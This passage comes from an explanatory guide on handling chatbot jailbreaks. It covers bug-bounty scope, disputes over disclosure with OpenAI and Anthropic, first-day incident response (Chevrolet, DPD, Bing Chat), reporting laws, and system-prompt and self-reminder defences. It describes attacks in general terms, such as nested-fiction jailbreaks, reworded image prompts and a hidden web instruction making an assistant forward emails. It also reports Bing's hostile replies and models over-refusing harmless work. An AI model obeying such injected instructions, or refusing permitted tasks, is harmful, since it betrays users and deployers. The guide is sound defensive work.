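However, the programme covers only universal jailbreaks that reveal biological threats. Anthropic has opened a separate one for jailbreaks that get hacking help from Fable 5, and its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* covers conventional flaws in its computer systems. A jailbreak that only helps with fraud fits none of the three. Someone who finds one may not know which team to tell, and a company can lose the report by forwarding it to the wrong mailbox. One general address, with a person sorting the reports, would avoid both problems.

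Participants in the biology programme must also sign a non-disclosure agreement. They can't publish a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it. The agreement keeps dangerous methods private, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the fix. Some researchers will prefer to give up the money and keep the right to publish.

A public contest can show how much effort an attack takes, which a single report usually can't. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to break a system protected by its filters in an eight-level challenge. The Decoder reported that someone passed all eight levels within six days, after participants had sent about 300,000 messages and spent an estimated 3,700 hours. At that point nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single one that worked on every level. These figures are totals for all participants, and a skilled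 attacker working alone might need far less effort.

Private reporting can also work without a prize. Willison described a paper in which researchers found a way to extract the normally hidden reasoning of several companies' models. They told the companies, which all acknowledged the report, and the same attacks no longer worked afterwards.

### Mindgard's reports on ChatGPT images

Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for security flaws, had a more frustrating experience with OpenAI in 2026. Its first report that year concerned sexualised images of real and fictitious people. According to Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026), the company found the problem on 1 January, told OpenAI on 28 January and published 22 days later, on 19 February.

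In May Mindgard reported another problem, which one of its researchers found by slightly altering a prompt that people had been sharing to make ChatGPT produce funny pictures. The altered prompt produced sexualised images and scenes of graphic violence. The BBC investigated, and Graphic Online carried its report in June under the headline *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*. Mindgard had shared its findings with OpenAI but received only an automated response. Its researchers believed that OpenAI had tried to block the prompt, but they could easily get around the block.

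After the BBC contacted OpenAI, the company said it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt" and used several layers of protection, including automated systems and human review. Mindgard then made a few more small changes to the prompt and again got disturbing images. OpenAI also said it had fixed the earlier problem with images of real people, but the researchers showed the BBC a new image they had made using another method.

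The problem was hard to fix partly because the prompt did not name the subject of the pictures, so a filter for forbidden requests had little to detect. Blocking known versions of the prompt does not stop new variations. A check on the finished image does not depend on the prompt's wording, but OpenAI said it had such checks, so they must have missed these images.

Mindgard later wrote that a follow-up audit had found the same behaviour after minor changes to the prompt, and that it was still waiting for a satisfactory fix. The company sells security testing and benefits from publicity, but the BBC saw some of the images itself, including one that Mindgard made after OpenAI's response. It isn't clear from this case how OpenAI handled the report internally. Engineers may already have been working on the problem when OpenAI sent its automated reply, and Mindgard's belief that OpenAI had tried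 to block the prompt is some evidence that they were. Even so, Mindgard had no way to tell OpenAI that the first fix had failed.

In July Mindgard reported similar results for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. According to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), the prompt was simple and never explicitly asked for sexual or violent content. But SpaceXAI warns users in its terms of service that Grok may produce such material, depending on the prompt. Whether this counts as a jailbreak therefore depends on which images the company was trying to prevent.

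### A report marked "resolved"

A complaint against Anthropic in December 2026 concerns a jailbreak called Inception, which uses nested fictional scenarios. David Kuszmar found it and reported it with the help of the CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports of security flaws to the companies responsible. The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists eight affected services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The group notified Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others on 6 March 2025 and published a general description 50 days later.

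The centre wrote that various companies had made statements and altered their services, but its published record includes a statement only from DeepSeek, and none from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Mistral or X. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, called the finding a traditional jailbreak and not a flaw in the system's architecture. The record lists DeepSeek as "not affected" by Inception but also names it among the services on which the jailbreak worked. This suggests that the usual categories for software flaws fit jailbreaks poorly.

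In *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, Kuszmar (2026) described several such methods in July 2026 and called for companies to slow deployment and be more open. *Anthropic* (2026), from the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr, reported his account of what happened next. He said Claude had been vulnerable to two of his seven methods and Anthropic had marked both reports "resolved", but when he tried Inception again a few days before the company's stock market flotation, the same prompts still worked. He complained that Anthropic did not answer his messages about it.

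This is Kuszmar's account, and it is unclear what "resolved" meant. Anthropic may have closed the report without fixing the problem. It may have fixed its models at the time and then released a new one with the same weakness. Or an engineer may have tested the prompts too few times. If a jailbreak still works on one attempt in ten, five attempts will all fail 59% of the time. Kuszmar argued that even a basic block list would have stopped the prompts. His criticism is fair if the wording was unchanged, since block lists catch exact copies.

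clawdbytes (2026) summarised another complaint, which a different person had published in May. That person claimed to have reported a serious flaw in Claude through fourteen channels and to have received only two messages from a human in 94 days. The allegation rests on one person's word and is much weaker evidence than the Inception case, where the CERT Coordination Center documented the original report.

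Companies could prevent many of these disputes with little effort. An employee can confirm that the report arrived, say whether it is in scope and give the finder a date for the next reply. When the company closes the report, it can state which model and filters it tested and how many attempts it made. It can then ask the finder to try again before calling the problem resolved.

### Whether to publish a jailbreak

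People who report a jailbreak and get no useful answer may publish it. Publicity can make a company act, as OpenAI did after the BBC's questions. Publication also lets others check the claim and alerts other developers whose models share the weakness. A deployer that learns of a jailbreak can restrict its own chatbot while it waits for the developer to fix the weakness.

The main argument against publishing a jailbreak is that anyone can copy it. Software companies face the same problem, but they can often patch a specific flaw. A jailbreak may exploit a general weakness in the model's training, and small variations will then keep working after the published version fails. Publication can also cause alarm before anyone has established how serious the jailbreak is. After a reported jailbreak led to government action against Fable 5 in June 2026, Willison worried that officials without technical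 knowledge would ban any model that could help people secure their code.

Anthropic's draft scale for rating hacking jailbreaks reflects the benefit of keeping them secret. One of its four measures is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A jailbreak gets the full score on this measure if it is public or so easy to find that it might as well be, and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential.

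That is a reasonable way to estimate immediate danger, but if a team uses the score to decide what to repair first, someone who doesn't publicize a jailbreak lowers the priority of their own report. The team can avoid this by giving confidential reports a fixed deadline, whatever their score.

In July 2026 the finder of a universal jailbreak withheld it. The argument for secrecy is strongest for jailbreaks that work this widely, but it leaves outsiders unable to check the finder's claims about how well the method works. Secrecy also doesn't help fix the model unless the developer gets the details, and it protects people for less time if other attackers are likely to find the same method.

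Finders can also publish part of what they know. The BBC described the images, OpenAI's response and the failure of the first repair, but not the prompt. The CERT Coordination Center named the affected services and described the two techniques without printing a working prompt. Readers could then ask the companies about the problem, though a general description can still help a skilled attacker. A finder can prepare the account when sending the private report and give the company a deadline by telling it when the account will appear. The finder can keep the working prompt private even if the deadline passes without a fix.

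## The first day: ranking, containing and reporting an incident

A chatbot team usually has to act on a jailbreak before it understands it. The evidence may be a cropped screenshot or a cluster of alarms, and other users may already be getting forbidden output. Microsoft's guidance on AI incidents therefore tells teams to stop the harm first and to investigate while they do so. The first day's work goes roughly in this order:

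1. The company names one person to command the response.
2. The team confirms that the jailbreak is real.
3. It ranks the severity.
4. It contains the harm.
5. It investigates the cause in parallel.

### Command and confirmation

Microsoft describes the person in command as someone who weighs the specialists' advice and makes the decisions, and whom everyone knows to be in charge. This person doesn't have to be the best engineer. The company should decide in advance what the commander may do without asking, such as switching off image generation at two in the morning, because having to find an executive first may use up the first hour. Microsoft also wants staff to feel safe raising an alarm early, because a late alarm can do much more harm than a needless one.

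To confirm a jailbreak, the team first checks the logs. If the log contains the forbidden reply, the jailbreak happened, and the team can act without reproducing it. If the log has expired, or the finder supplied only a screenshot, the team has to repeat the input many times. If a jailbreak works on one attempt in ten, the team needs 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. If it works on one attempt in a hundred, the team needs 299. A script can run either test quickly. Someone who knows the subject should also check whether the reply is useful.

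None of this should delay containment when the alleged output is very dangerous. A team can restrict a feature because of a plausible report and restore it an hour later if the report is wrong.

### Ranking severity

The team ranks the jailbreak to decide how much disruption to accept in stopping it. The ranking depends mainly on what the output lets someone do, how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, how easily it spreads, and whether the chatbot can act through tools.

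The value of a jailbreak's output to attackers depends on what they could do without it. Anthropic's draft scale for hacking jailbreaks, which runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), measures this "capability gain" against existing tools. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find this flaw would have been serious when no other tool could find it, but would score zero today because every scanner detects it. The score also falls if many of the answers are wrong and it takes an expert to pick out the right ones.

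The second consideration is breadth. On Anthropic's scale, a technique that works on a single software flaw scores zero for breadth, and one that works on many targets or kinds of attack scores higher. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes another scoring system that counts how many models and companies a jailbreak affects and how easily a user can turn it to a new subject. Other companies' exposure is a good reason to warn them the same day, but it makes no difference to a team's decision about switching off its own feature.

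A jailbreak spreads faster when attackers can find it easily and need little skill to use it. Anthropic scores these two factors separately. A jailbreak that anyone can copy from social media is urgent even if its output is only moderately harmful. If its use doubles every two hours, a twelve-hour delay multiplies hourly use by 64.

Anthropic adds the four scores to get a provisional level. It describes the scale as logarithmic in spirit, with each level several times as serious as the one below, so adding scores works roughly like multiplying the quantities behind them. A jailbreak with no capability gain could still collect points for being public and easy to use, so Anthropic stops scoring when the gain is zero. A secret, narrow and unreliable jailbreak might score low even if it had exposed a critical unknown flaw in software that millions of people use. Reviewers may therefore raise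 the level, but not lower it. They may also raise it if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another open weakness.

None of the four measures directly covers whether the chatbot can take actions, such as sending emails or issuing refunds. If it can, the harm may be complete before anyone reads the reply. If it only writes text, a person still has to do something with the text. A general-purpose team also needs to consider who gets hurt, which Microsoft thinks matters more in AI incidents than the usual security metrics. For example, it considers wrong medical information worse than a wrong answer to a trivia question.

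The cases in this table are invented, and the responses are a reasonable starting point for discussion.

| Case | Main reason for the ranking | First-day response |
|---|---|---|
| Users get the chatbot to swear at its owner and post the results | It spreads fast but enables nothing | Low: fix it in working hours |
| A public jailbreak produces convincing scam messages | Many people can copy it, though scammers have other tools | Medium: block known versions within the hour and search for variations |
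| A hidden instruction in a web page makes an assistant forward private emails | The chatbot itself does the harm, and the user is the victim | High: disconnect the email tool at once |
| A researcher privately reports a universal jailbreak that gives accurate help with biological weapons | The possible harm is extreme, even though few people know the method | Critical: restrict the subject or the model until a stronger filter is ready |

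Companies have not yet agreed on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. After the US government's action against Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic said the industry had no consistent way to evaluate or respond to jailbreaks (Quartz, 2026). *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a November proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. The proposal is modeled on CVSS, the system software companies use to rate security flaws, and grades jailbreaks on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. A shared scale would let companies and governments discuss a jailbreak in the same terms, though companies would still have an incentive to give their own products' jailbreaks low scores.

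Universal jailbreaks may also be too common for teams to rank incidents by breadth alone. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that one of its authors found tens to hundreds of them in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. A team that took its product offline for each one would have it offline most of the time, so teams have to rank incidents mostly by what the output enables.

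### Microsoft's three stages

Microsoft divides its response into three stages. In the first hour, the team tries to reduce active harm with quick measures such as blocking known inputs, adding filters and restricting access. Over the next 24 hours, it looks for the wider pattern and extends those measures to thousands of related items, which requires automation because people can't review so many. The third stage is the repair itself, such as retraining a filter or adjusting the model. This takes longer, which Microsoft considers acceptable because the earlier measures limit the harm in the meantime.

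For the scam jailbreak in the table, the team would first block the published text. During the rest of the day, it would search the logs for messages with similar wording or similar replies, block the variations it found, and estimate how many users had succeeded. The search would also give the team real examples for retraining the filter.

Microsoft calls block lists a necessary tool for the emergency but "a losing proposition as a permanent solution", because attackers adapt, as Mindgard did with its ChatGPT prompt. A block list lowers the count of successful attacks, and a team can mistake that drop for a repair. Microsoft recommends close monitoring after each stage, since one passed test is weak evidence about a system whose replies vary.

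The people doing this work may spend days reading graphic, violent or exploitative material. Microsoft says such exposure has measurable psychological effects, which differ from the strain of studying malware or server logs. Exhausted staff also make worse decisions. Microsoft advises managers to discuss these risks with the team before an incident, and to schedule breaks and structured handovers during a long one. Some teams do visual puzzles or similar activities during breaks, because these may reduce the effect of disturbing material. Companies that already employ content moderators can use their working methods.

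### What each containment option costs

Every quick measure either misses some attacks or hurts some ordinary users, and most do both.

| Option | What it stops | What it costs or misses |
|---|---|---|
| Block known inputs | Exact copies, and near copies if the filter looks for similar text | Misses reworded versions; may block people who quote the text to discuss it |
| Shorten conversations | Attacks that build up over many turns | Interrupts long legitimate work; does nothing against an attack in a single message |
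| Switch off a feature | Everything that depends on the feature, such as a tool or image generation | All users lose the feature, including paying customers who rely on it |
| Suspend accounts | The known attackers, for a while | Attackers can open new accounts; mistakes punish innocent users |
| Roll back | Failures that a recent change introduced | Loses the update's improvements; fails if the jailbreak also worked before |
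| Take the chatbot offline | All misuse of that chatbot | All users lose the service |

If the team can identify the vulnerable feature, switching it off is usually better than blocking individual prompts. If the team knows only that the trouble began after a recent update, the obvious option is to roll that update back, and a few test runs on the older version will show whether this would help. Suspending accounts makes sense when a handful of people are doing serious harm, but it does little against a jailbreak that thousands have copied.

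A team can also start with a broad measure and narrow it. Turning off all file uploads for three hours while someone writes a filter for one kind of file may briefly annoy many users, but attackers can't use uploads in the meantime. Starting with the narrowest block and widening it each time an attacker gets through gives attackers several chances. That may still be the right choice for a low-ranked jailbreak, because each success does little harm and a broad block would disrupt many users.

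Before changing anything, the team should take a few minutes to save the current system prompt, filter settings and model version. This step is easy to forget, but investigators need these records to rerun the original exchange.

### Deployers with fewer options: Chevrolet and DPD

To respond quickly, a deployer often restricts its chatbot or removes it. Two small incidents from the early days of customer-service chatbots are typical.

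In December 2023, a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, had a website chatbot supplied by an outside software company and running on OpenAI's technology. A visitor gave the chatbot new instructions about how to treat customers, and it agreed to sell him a large new SUV for one dollar. Screenshots spread, other people began testing the chatbot for fun, and it was soon removed from the site. Nobody got a car at that price, and the dealership's main losses were some embarrassment and the use of a tool that answered routine questions.

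In January 2024, a customer of the parcel company DPD in Britain could not get help with a missing parcel and began to play with the company's chatbot. It swore when he asked it to and wrote a poem about how bad DPD was. DPD blamed an error after a system update and immediately disabled the AI part of the chat. The company could do this with little disruption because the AI was only one part of its customer service, and people could still reach human staff.

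Both failures were minor because the chatbots could only talk. A deployer whose chatbot can issue contracts or refunds needs a switch that disconnects those tools and leaves the conversation running. It also needs a non-AI route for customers, so that they can still get help when the model is off. A deployer can also check for itself whether the behaviour began with an update, a question raised by the DPD case. If it did, an older version might be safe to use while the supplier works on a repair.

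### Bing Chat in February 2023

Microsoft faced a much larger version of the problem when it put a chatbot into its Bing search engine. The company was both a developer and a deployer, since it had adapted a model from OpenAI. It released the chatbot to a limited group of users in early February 2023, and within days they were posting alarming conversations.

*Bing* (Willison, 2023) collects several examples from Microsoft's chatbot. When one user asked where a new film was showing, the chatbot insisted that the year was still 2022, accused him of being rude and told him to apologise. A student who had earlier got the chatbot to reveal its system prompt asked for its opinion of him, and it replied, "I will not harm you unless you harm me first". Only the student had been testing the chatbot's limits, so Microsoft was dealing with a behaviour failure and deliberate attacks at the same time,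 and the two had partly the same cause.

Mikhail Parakhin, then Microsoft's head of advertising and web services, explained on Twitter that in long conversations the model mixed up who had said what. Labels in the transcript mark the speakers, but if the model mixes them up, it may continue the pattern of the text, and an argument will most likely continue as an argument. Some users exploited this by sending rude or strange messages for several turns, until the model began predicting the user's next message instead of replying.

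Microsoft gave a similar account in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the preview's first week. The company had found that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its intended tone. The model also tended to mirror users' tone. The post also reported that 71% of the ratings on the AI-generated answers were thumbs-up, but these ratings were mostly for search answers and reflected little of the conversations that were making news.

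#### The missing complaints

The trouble surprised Parakhin. He said the chatbot had been running for a year in several markets, mostly India and Indonesia, with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". The company had concentrated on accuracy, security and its standard checks for responsible AI.

That silence was weak evidence. Parakhin said that the chatbot had changed gradually over the period. The first version ran on an older in-house model, and the one at launch ran on the best model OpenAI had produced so far, so for much of the quiet year people were using different software. Most conversations were also one to three turns long, too short for the confusion to develop. The essayist Gwern Branwen disputed that there had been no warnings. He wrote that Microsoft's pilot users had reported this behaviour, and that a trial with unsophisticated users is a poor substitute for one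 with the people who were already breaking ChatGPT as a hobby.

#### The cap and its gradual removal

On 17 February, about ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited each session to five turns and each user to 50 turns a day, where a turn is one question and one reply. At the end of a session, the user had to clear the conversation and start again, so that old turns could no longer confuse the model. Microsoft said the vast majority of users found their answer within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

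The five-turn cap suited the cause Microsoft had identified, because it ended sessions well before the point, at around 15 questions, where problems tended to appear. Parakhin called it "Not the best way—just the fastest." The cap required no training, and Microsoft could estimate in advance how many people it would affect.

Limiting session length was less effective against deliberate attacks. An attack that takes only one or two messages works just as well in a short session, and a limit of 50 turns a day still allows ten five-turn sessions. If a jailbreak succeeds in one session out of twenty, ten sessions give about a 40% chance of at least one success that day.

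Users disliked the cap. When Parakhin polled his Twitter followers, 94% of the 64 who replied wanted more than six turns a session and 60 a day. People who follow a search executive are not typical users, but Microsoft was hearing the same request elsewhere. Within days it raised the limits to six and 60 and promised to bring back longer chats. Parakhin said Microsoft could not simply lift the limits because users often changed the subject in the middle of a session and the model tried to carry on with the old one. Detecting the change would take an extra model call for each message, and the computing capacity this used would mean a longer wait for people on the waiting list.

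Microsoft loosened the limits as its repairs took effect. Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023) reported the daily increase to 100 on 24 February. Microsoft raised the limits to ten turns a session and 120 a day on 8 March, according to Digital Trends (2023). Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023) reported that users had 30 turns a session and 300 a day by 1 June. Over the same period Microsoft also changed the model and prompts and added a selector for the chatbot's style, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. But the sequence is a good example of containment, because the team imposed a crude limit within days, then relaxed it gradually over fifteen weeks while watching for the problems to return.

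#### Could Microsoft have found the problem before launch?

Parakhin argued that Microsoft could not have found every problem in the lab. It had set the chatbot to attack itself and fixed the problems this exposed, but he said an automated attacker was less creative than real users and too polite by default. The long conversations that caused the trouble were rare in ordinary use and had only recently come to light. When someone showed him a new prompt hack, he admired it but complained that the team would never ship improvements if closing such loopholes kept distracting it.

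Branwen thought this attitude was the problem. He compared it to the software industry of the 1990s, when companies released insecure products and patched each hole as it appeared, and he wrote that Microsoft had spent much of the following two decades recovering. Patching after release had worked for ordinary software and for earlier, weaker chatbots, but he expected it to work badly for a more capable model whose failures do not come from separate bugs that an engineer can fix one by one. He also pointed out that by February 2023 people had been publishing attacks on ChatGPT for months, so Microsoft did not need to wait for its own users to discover them.

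Later reporting supported part of his case. Microsoft released the model even though, according to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI had warned it about doing so without more training and had said it would take time to reduce inaccurate or bizarre replies.

Parakhin was right that real users find things that testers miss, and every later case in this field supports this. But it justifies a cautious launch as much as a fast one. Microsoft knew that most conversations lasted one to three turns, so it could have started with a cap of five or ten turns and raised it as evidence came in. It would have learned much the same from its users, with far fewer disturbing conversations. It would have learned about very long sessions more slowly, but that seems acceptable.

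### Who must be told, and by when

A deployer should tell the developer about a jailbreak on the first day. Customers need to know if the incident exposed their data or changed something they rely on. Microsoft advises companies to state in such messages what they know, what they suspect and what they are doing.

Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* distinguishes responding to an incident, which means containing it and recovering, from reporting it, which means formally notifying an authority of an event that meets a legal definition. Most jailbreaks never meet such a definition. As of December 2026, three laws on advanced AI matter most for reporting to governments.

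The EU's AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires these providers to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and to national authorities where appropriate, "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

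- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act sets no deadline in days for these providers, but those that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to send a first report within two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

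California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the text of the law reproduced by Counsel Stack. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an authority that can act, such as the police. For misuse through a jailbreak, the relevant category is harm from a catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's analysis describes this as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, though the law itself also counts serious injuries towards the 50. This category covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but cyberattacks only if the model carries them out without meaningful human oversight.

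New York's deadline is shorter, but New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) does not take effect until 1 January 2027. According to Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025), developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after determining that one has occurred. New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) requires a short report with the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Members of the public will also be able to file reports.

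The table applies the two laws already in force to some typical cases, assuming the model is large enough for both to cover it. A lawyer might disagree about the borderline cases.

| Case | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot insults its users, or offers a car for a dollar | No | No |
| A researcher privately reports a universal jailbreak for weapons help, and nobody has misused it | No | No |
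| A jailbroken chatbot makes sexual images of real people | Possibly, as a breach of fundamental rights law | No |
| A criminal uses a jailbroken model to help shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies | Yes | Probably not, because a person directed the attack and the harm is below the threshold |
| A jailbreak gives expert help with a biological weapon that injures hundreds of people | Yes | Yes |

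The privately reported universal jailbreak would rank as critical on the first day because of the harm it could cause, but neither law requires the developer to tell anyone, because both cover only harm that has already happened. The Frontier Model Forum defends narrow definitions because a flood of minor reports would hide the important ones, and it thinks voluntary channels suit near misses better. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about threats and weaknesses, including jailbreaks. They have an interest in this view because they would have to file the extra reports, but the argument about volume is sound, given how many accounts developers ban. A duty to report only confirmed universal jailbreaks for the most dangerous subjects would produce far fewer reports.

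Outsiders will learn little from the reports companies do file. The California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts them from public records requests. State legislators and the governor can see them, but those copies may omit what companies call trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). The Office of Emergency Services' first yearly report on these incidents is due to the legislature on 1 January 2027, according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

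Smaller incidents can still trigger older laws. If a prompt injection exposes customers' personal data, EU data protection law generally gives the company responsible for the data 72 hours to notify the regulator, whether it developed the model or only deployed it. California's deadline runs from when an incident is discovered, and New York's will run from when it is judged to qualify. The person in command should therefore write down both times as they occur, because reconstructing them from chat messages two weeks later is difficult and may look self-serving.

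## Changing the system prompt

After quick measures have limited the harm, a team tries to fix the problem itself. It often starts with the system prompt, because an edit needs no training and quickly reaches every new conversation. OpenAI edited its system prompt on the Sunday night before it rolled back its sycophantic GPT-4o update. If an edit makes things worse, the team can restore the old wording just as quickly.

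This ease also tempts teams to rely on the prompt too much. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) reviewed 287 research papers on system prompts and similar instructions. Some papers described a prompt edit as an almost seamless way to change a model's behaviour, but others found that people can't predict what their instructions will do and have to work by trial and error. Neumann and colleagues warned that rules written in plain language can give policymakers a "false sense of control", and a chatbot team that has just added a rule runs the same risk.

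### Why the model may not follow the rule

A system prompt changes how likely each reply is, but so does everything else in the conversation. Developers train their models to prioritize the system prompt when instructions conflict, but this is only a tendency learned from examples, and nothing enforces it unless the team adds a filter. Several hundred words of role-play from a user may outweigh a one-sentence rule in the system prompt.

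*Control Illusion* (2025) tested models on pairs of conflicting instructions. The models followed an instruction 75% to 91% of the time when nothing conflicted with it. When an instruction in the system prompt conflicted with one in the user's message, the models did not reliably follow the system prompt.

Newer models do better. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 commercial and open models and settings. In one group of tests, the user asked for something the system prompt ruled out, such as a forbidden word. The models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time on average (88.7% for commercial models and 78.6% for open ones). The requests were fairly simple, so a skilled attacker should succeed more often.

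The wording of the rule made a large difference. On 99 of these tests, a plain statement of the rule held 78.3% of the time. A firmer version, which also told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule, held 93.2% of the time. A third version added a scripted refusal, and the score fell to 85.0%. Some or all of that drop may have come from models that refused in their own words, which also counted as a failure. The drop is still a reason to test a scripted refusal before using it.

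Warnings against prompt injection had less consistent results. McCauley and colleagues hid instructions in material that models got from their tools, and found that a detailed warning in the system prompt raised average resistance from 63.4% to 76.2%. Resistance rose from 31% to 89% for one version of Grok but stayed at about 5% for one version of Qwen. A warning that works on one model may therefore not work on another.

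Even a good rule can still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. If it cuts a jailbreak's success rate from 10% to 2%, the attacker needs 35 attempts instead of seven for at least an even chance of success, and a program can make 35 attempts in minutes.

Adding rules can also weaken the existing ones. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) found that models did significantly worse on a set of handwritten tests when the system prompt also contained a list of banned words. Some papers reviewed by Neumann and colleagues found that results became less stable when guidelines were added or reordered. A team that adds a rule after every incident may end up with a long prompt in which each rule works less well than it would alone.

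### Making the change

If customers get a garden centre's chatbot to promise them discounts, for example, the team should write the narrowest rule that covers the problem.

| | Broad rule | Narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Never discuss prices or discounts." | "Quote only the prices and offers listed above. If a customer asks for any other discount, say that only staff can agree to one." |
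| A customer asks what a bag of compost costs | The chatbot refuses | The chatbot gives the price |
| A customer asks if the spring sale is still on | The chatbot refuses | The chatbot checks the list and answers |
| A user invents a story in which the chatbot is a generous manager | The chatbot should refuse, but may not | The same |

The narrow rule also gives the model something useful to include in a refusal, and it may be easier to follow. In tests by McCauley and colleagues, models followed a ban on using one particular tool 89.5% of the time, but a ban on using any tool only 53.2% of the time. This is only suggestive, because the tests of the two bans differed in other ways and the rules were about tools rather than prices.

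The narrow rule describes the result the team wants to prevent and leaves out the story about the manager, because attackers can easily change the story and still ask for the discount. If the prompt leaks, readers can also learn the attack from a rule that describes it.

Next, the team runs the old and new prompts on the same inputs. These should include the new jailbreak and reworded versions of it, older jailbreaks that existing rules were meant to stop, and harmless requests that resemble what the new rule forbids. The test has to use the complete prompt, the current model and the normal temperature, and run each input enough times to account for random variation in the replies. Someone should read the refusals of harmless requests, because the number of refusals won't show which customers the rule has hurt.

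A second person then reads the wording and the results before approving the change. Because whoever wrote the rule knows what it is supposed to mean, a fresh reader is more likely to notice a second meaning or a conflict with another rule. The company needs a reviewer available at night, or staff will bypass the requirement during the first serious incident.

After approval, the team can give the new prompt to a small share of users and compare their conversations with everyone else's. This is a good test for over-refusal, but a poor one for jailbreaks because they are so rare. In the earlier example of 1,000 jailbreaks among 10 million daily conversations, releasing the prompt to 1% of users for an hour would cover about 4,200 conversations and probably no jailbreaks. The team therefore has to rely on the earlier tests for evidence that the rule stops the jailbreak. If the jailbreak is very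 dangerous, the team should release the rule to everyone at once and study the side effects afterwards.

When a conversation is already open, the product can insert the new prompt with the next message. But the transcript may still contain earlier forbidden replies, and the model tends to continue in the same way, so it is safer to end the conversation.

Finally, the team records the exact text, the time of release, the author, the approver, the reason, the test results and the model version. It should also set a date to review the rule, since a rule written for one model may be useless or harmful on the next. Regulators don't yet require these records. Developers who follow the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI are expected to give evaluators the system prompt, but Neumann and colleagues point out that the code does not require version numbers, a log of changes or new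 tests after an edit.

### What a safety reminder achieves

Some prompt changes are meant to stop jailbreaks in general. The best studied is the self-reminder, which comes from an experiment by Xie, Yi and colleagues in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders* (2023). They placed the user's message between two short reminders to answer responsibly and avoid harmful or misleading content. They hoped this would counter jailbreaks that put the model into an unrestricted "mode", as many did at the time.

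The researchers combined 58 jailbreaks from a public website with ten harmful requests. The attacks succeeded against GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT, 67% of the time without the reminder and 19% of the time with it. The reminder did not noticeably hurt GPT-3.5's performance on a standard set of language tasks. But those tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, contain little that a model would refuse, so they were a weak test for over-refusal.

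How well a reminder works depends on the model's earlier training. Vicuna, an open model whose developers had put little emphasis on safety, gave forbidden output for 70% of the attacks with the reminder, down from 87% without it. Xie and colleagues had expected this, since a reminder can only help a model apply values it has already learned. The reminder was also less effective against jailbreaks that told the model to leave out warnings, and against requests for misinformation, which are less obviously harmful than some others.

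Three studies from 2026 tested the self-reminder on newer models. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) used eight open models and chose jailbreaks that had already worked on each one. The self-reminder cut their success rate from 96% to 41%. Mia and colleagues ran nine kinds of attack against Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. With the self-reminder, the average success rate fell from 34% to 6.4%, but refusals of safe questions rose from 8% to 22%.

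The third study had the least encouraging result. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) gave 72 models simulated control of a hospital robot and told them directly, without jailbreaks, to do harmful things such as ignoring an emergency alarm. On the 17 least safe models, the reminder lowered the share of harmful responses only from 90.1% to 84.6%. With the reminder, one small medical model went from refusing 7% of harmless instructions to refusing 96%, which would make the robot useless.

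| Experiment | Model | Harmful inputs | Harmful replies without the reminder | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Jailbreaks, with the weakest removed | 67% | 19% |
| Xie and colleagues | GPT-4 | The same | 20% | 5% |
| Xie and colleagues | Vicuna | The same | 87% | 70% |
| Weng and colleagues | Eight open models | Jailbreaks that had worked on the same model | 96% | 41% |
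| Mia and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Nine kinds of jailbreak, whether or not they had worked | 34% | 6% |
| Nakao and Takemoto | The 17 least safe of 72 models | Plain harmful instructions to a robot | 90% | 85% |

#### Why the results differ

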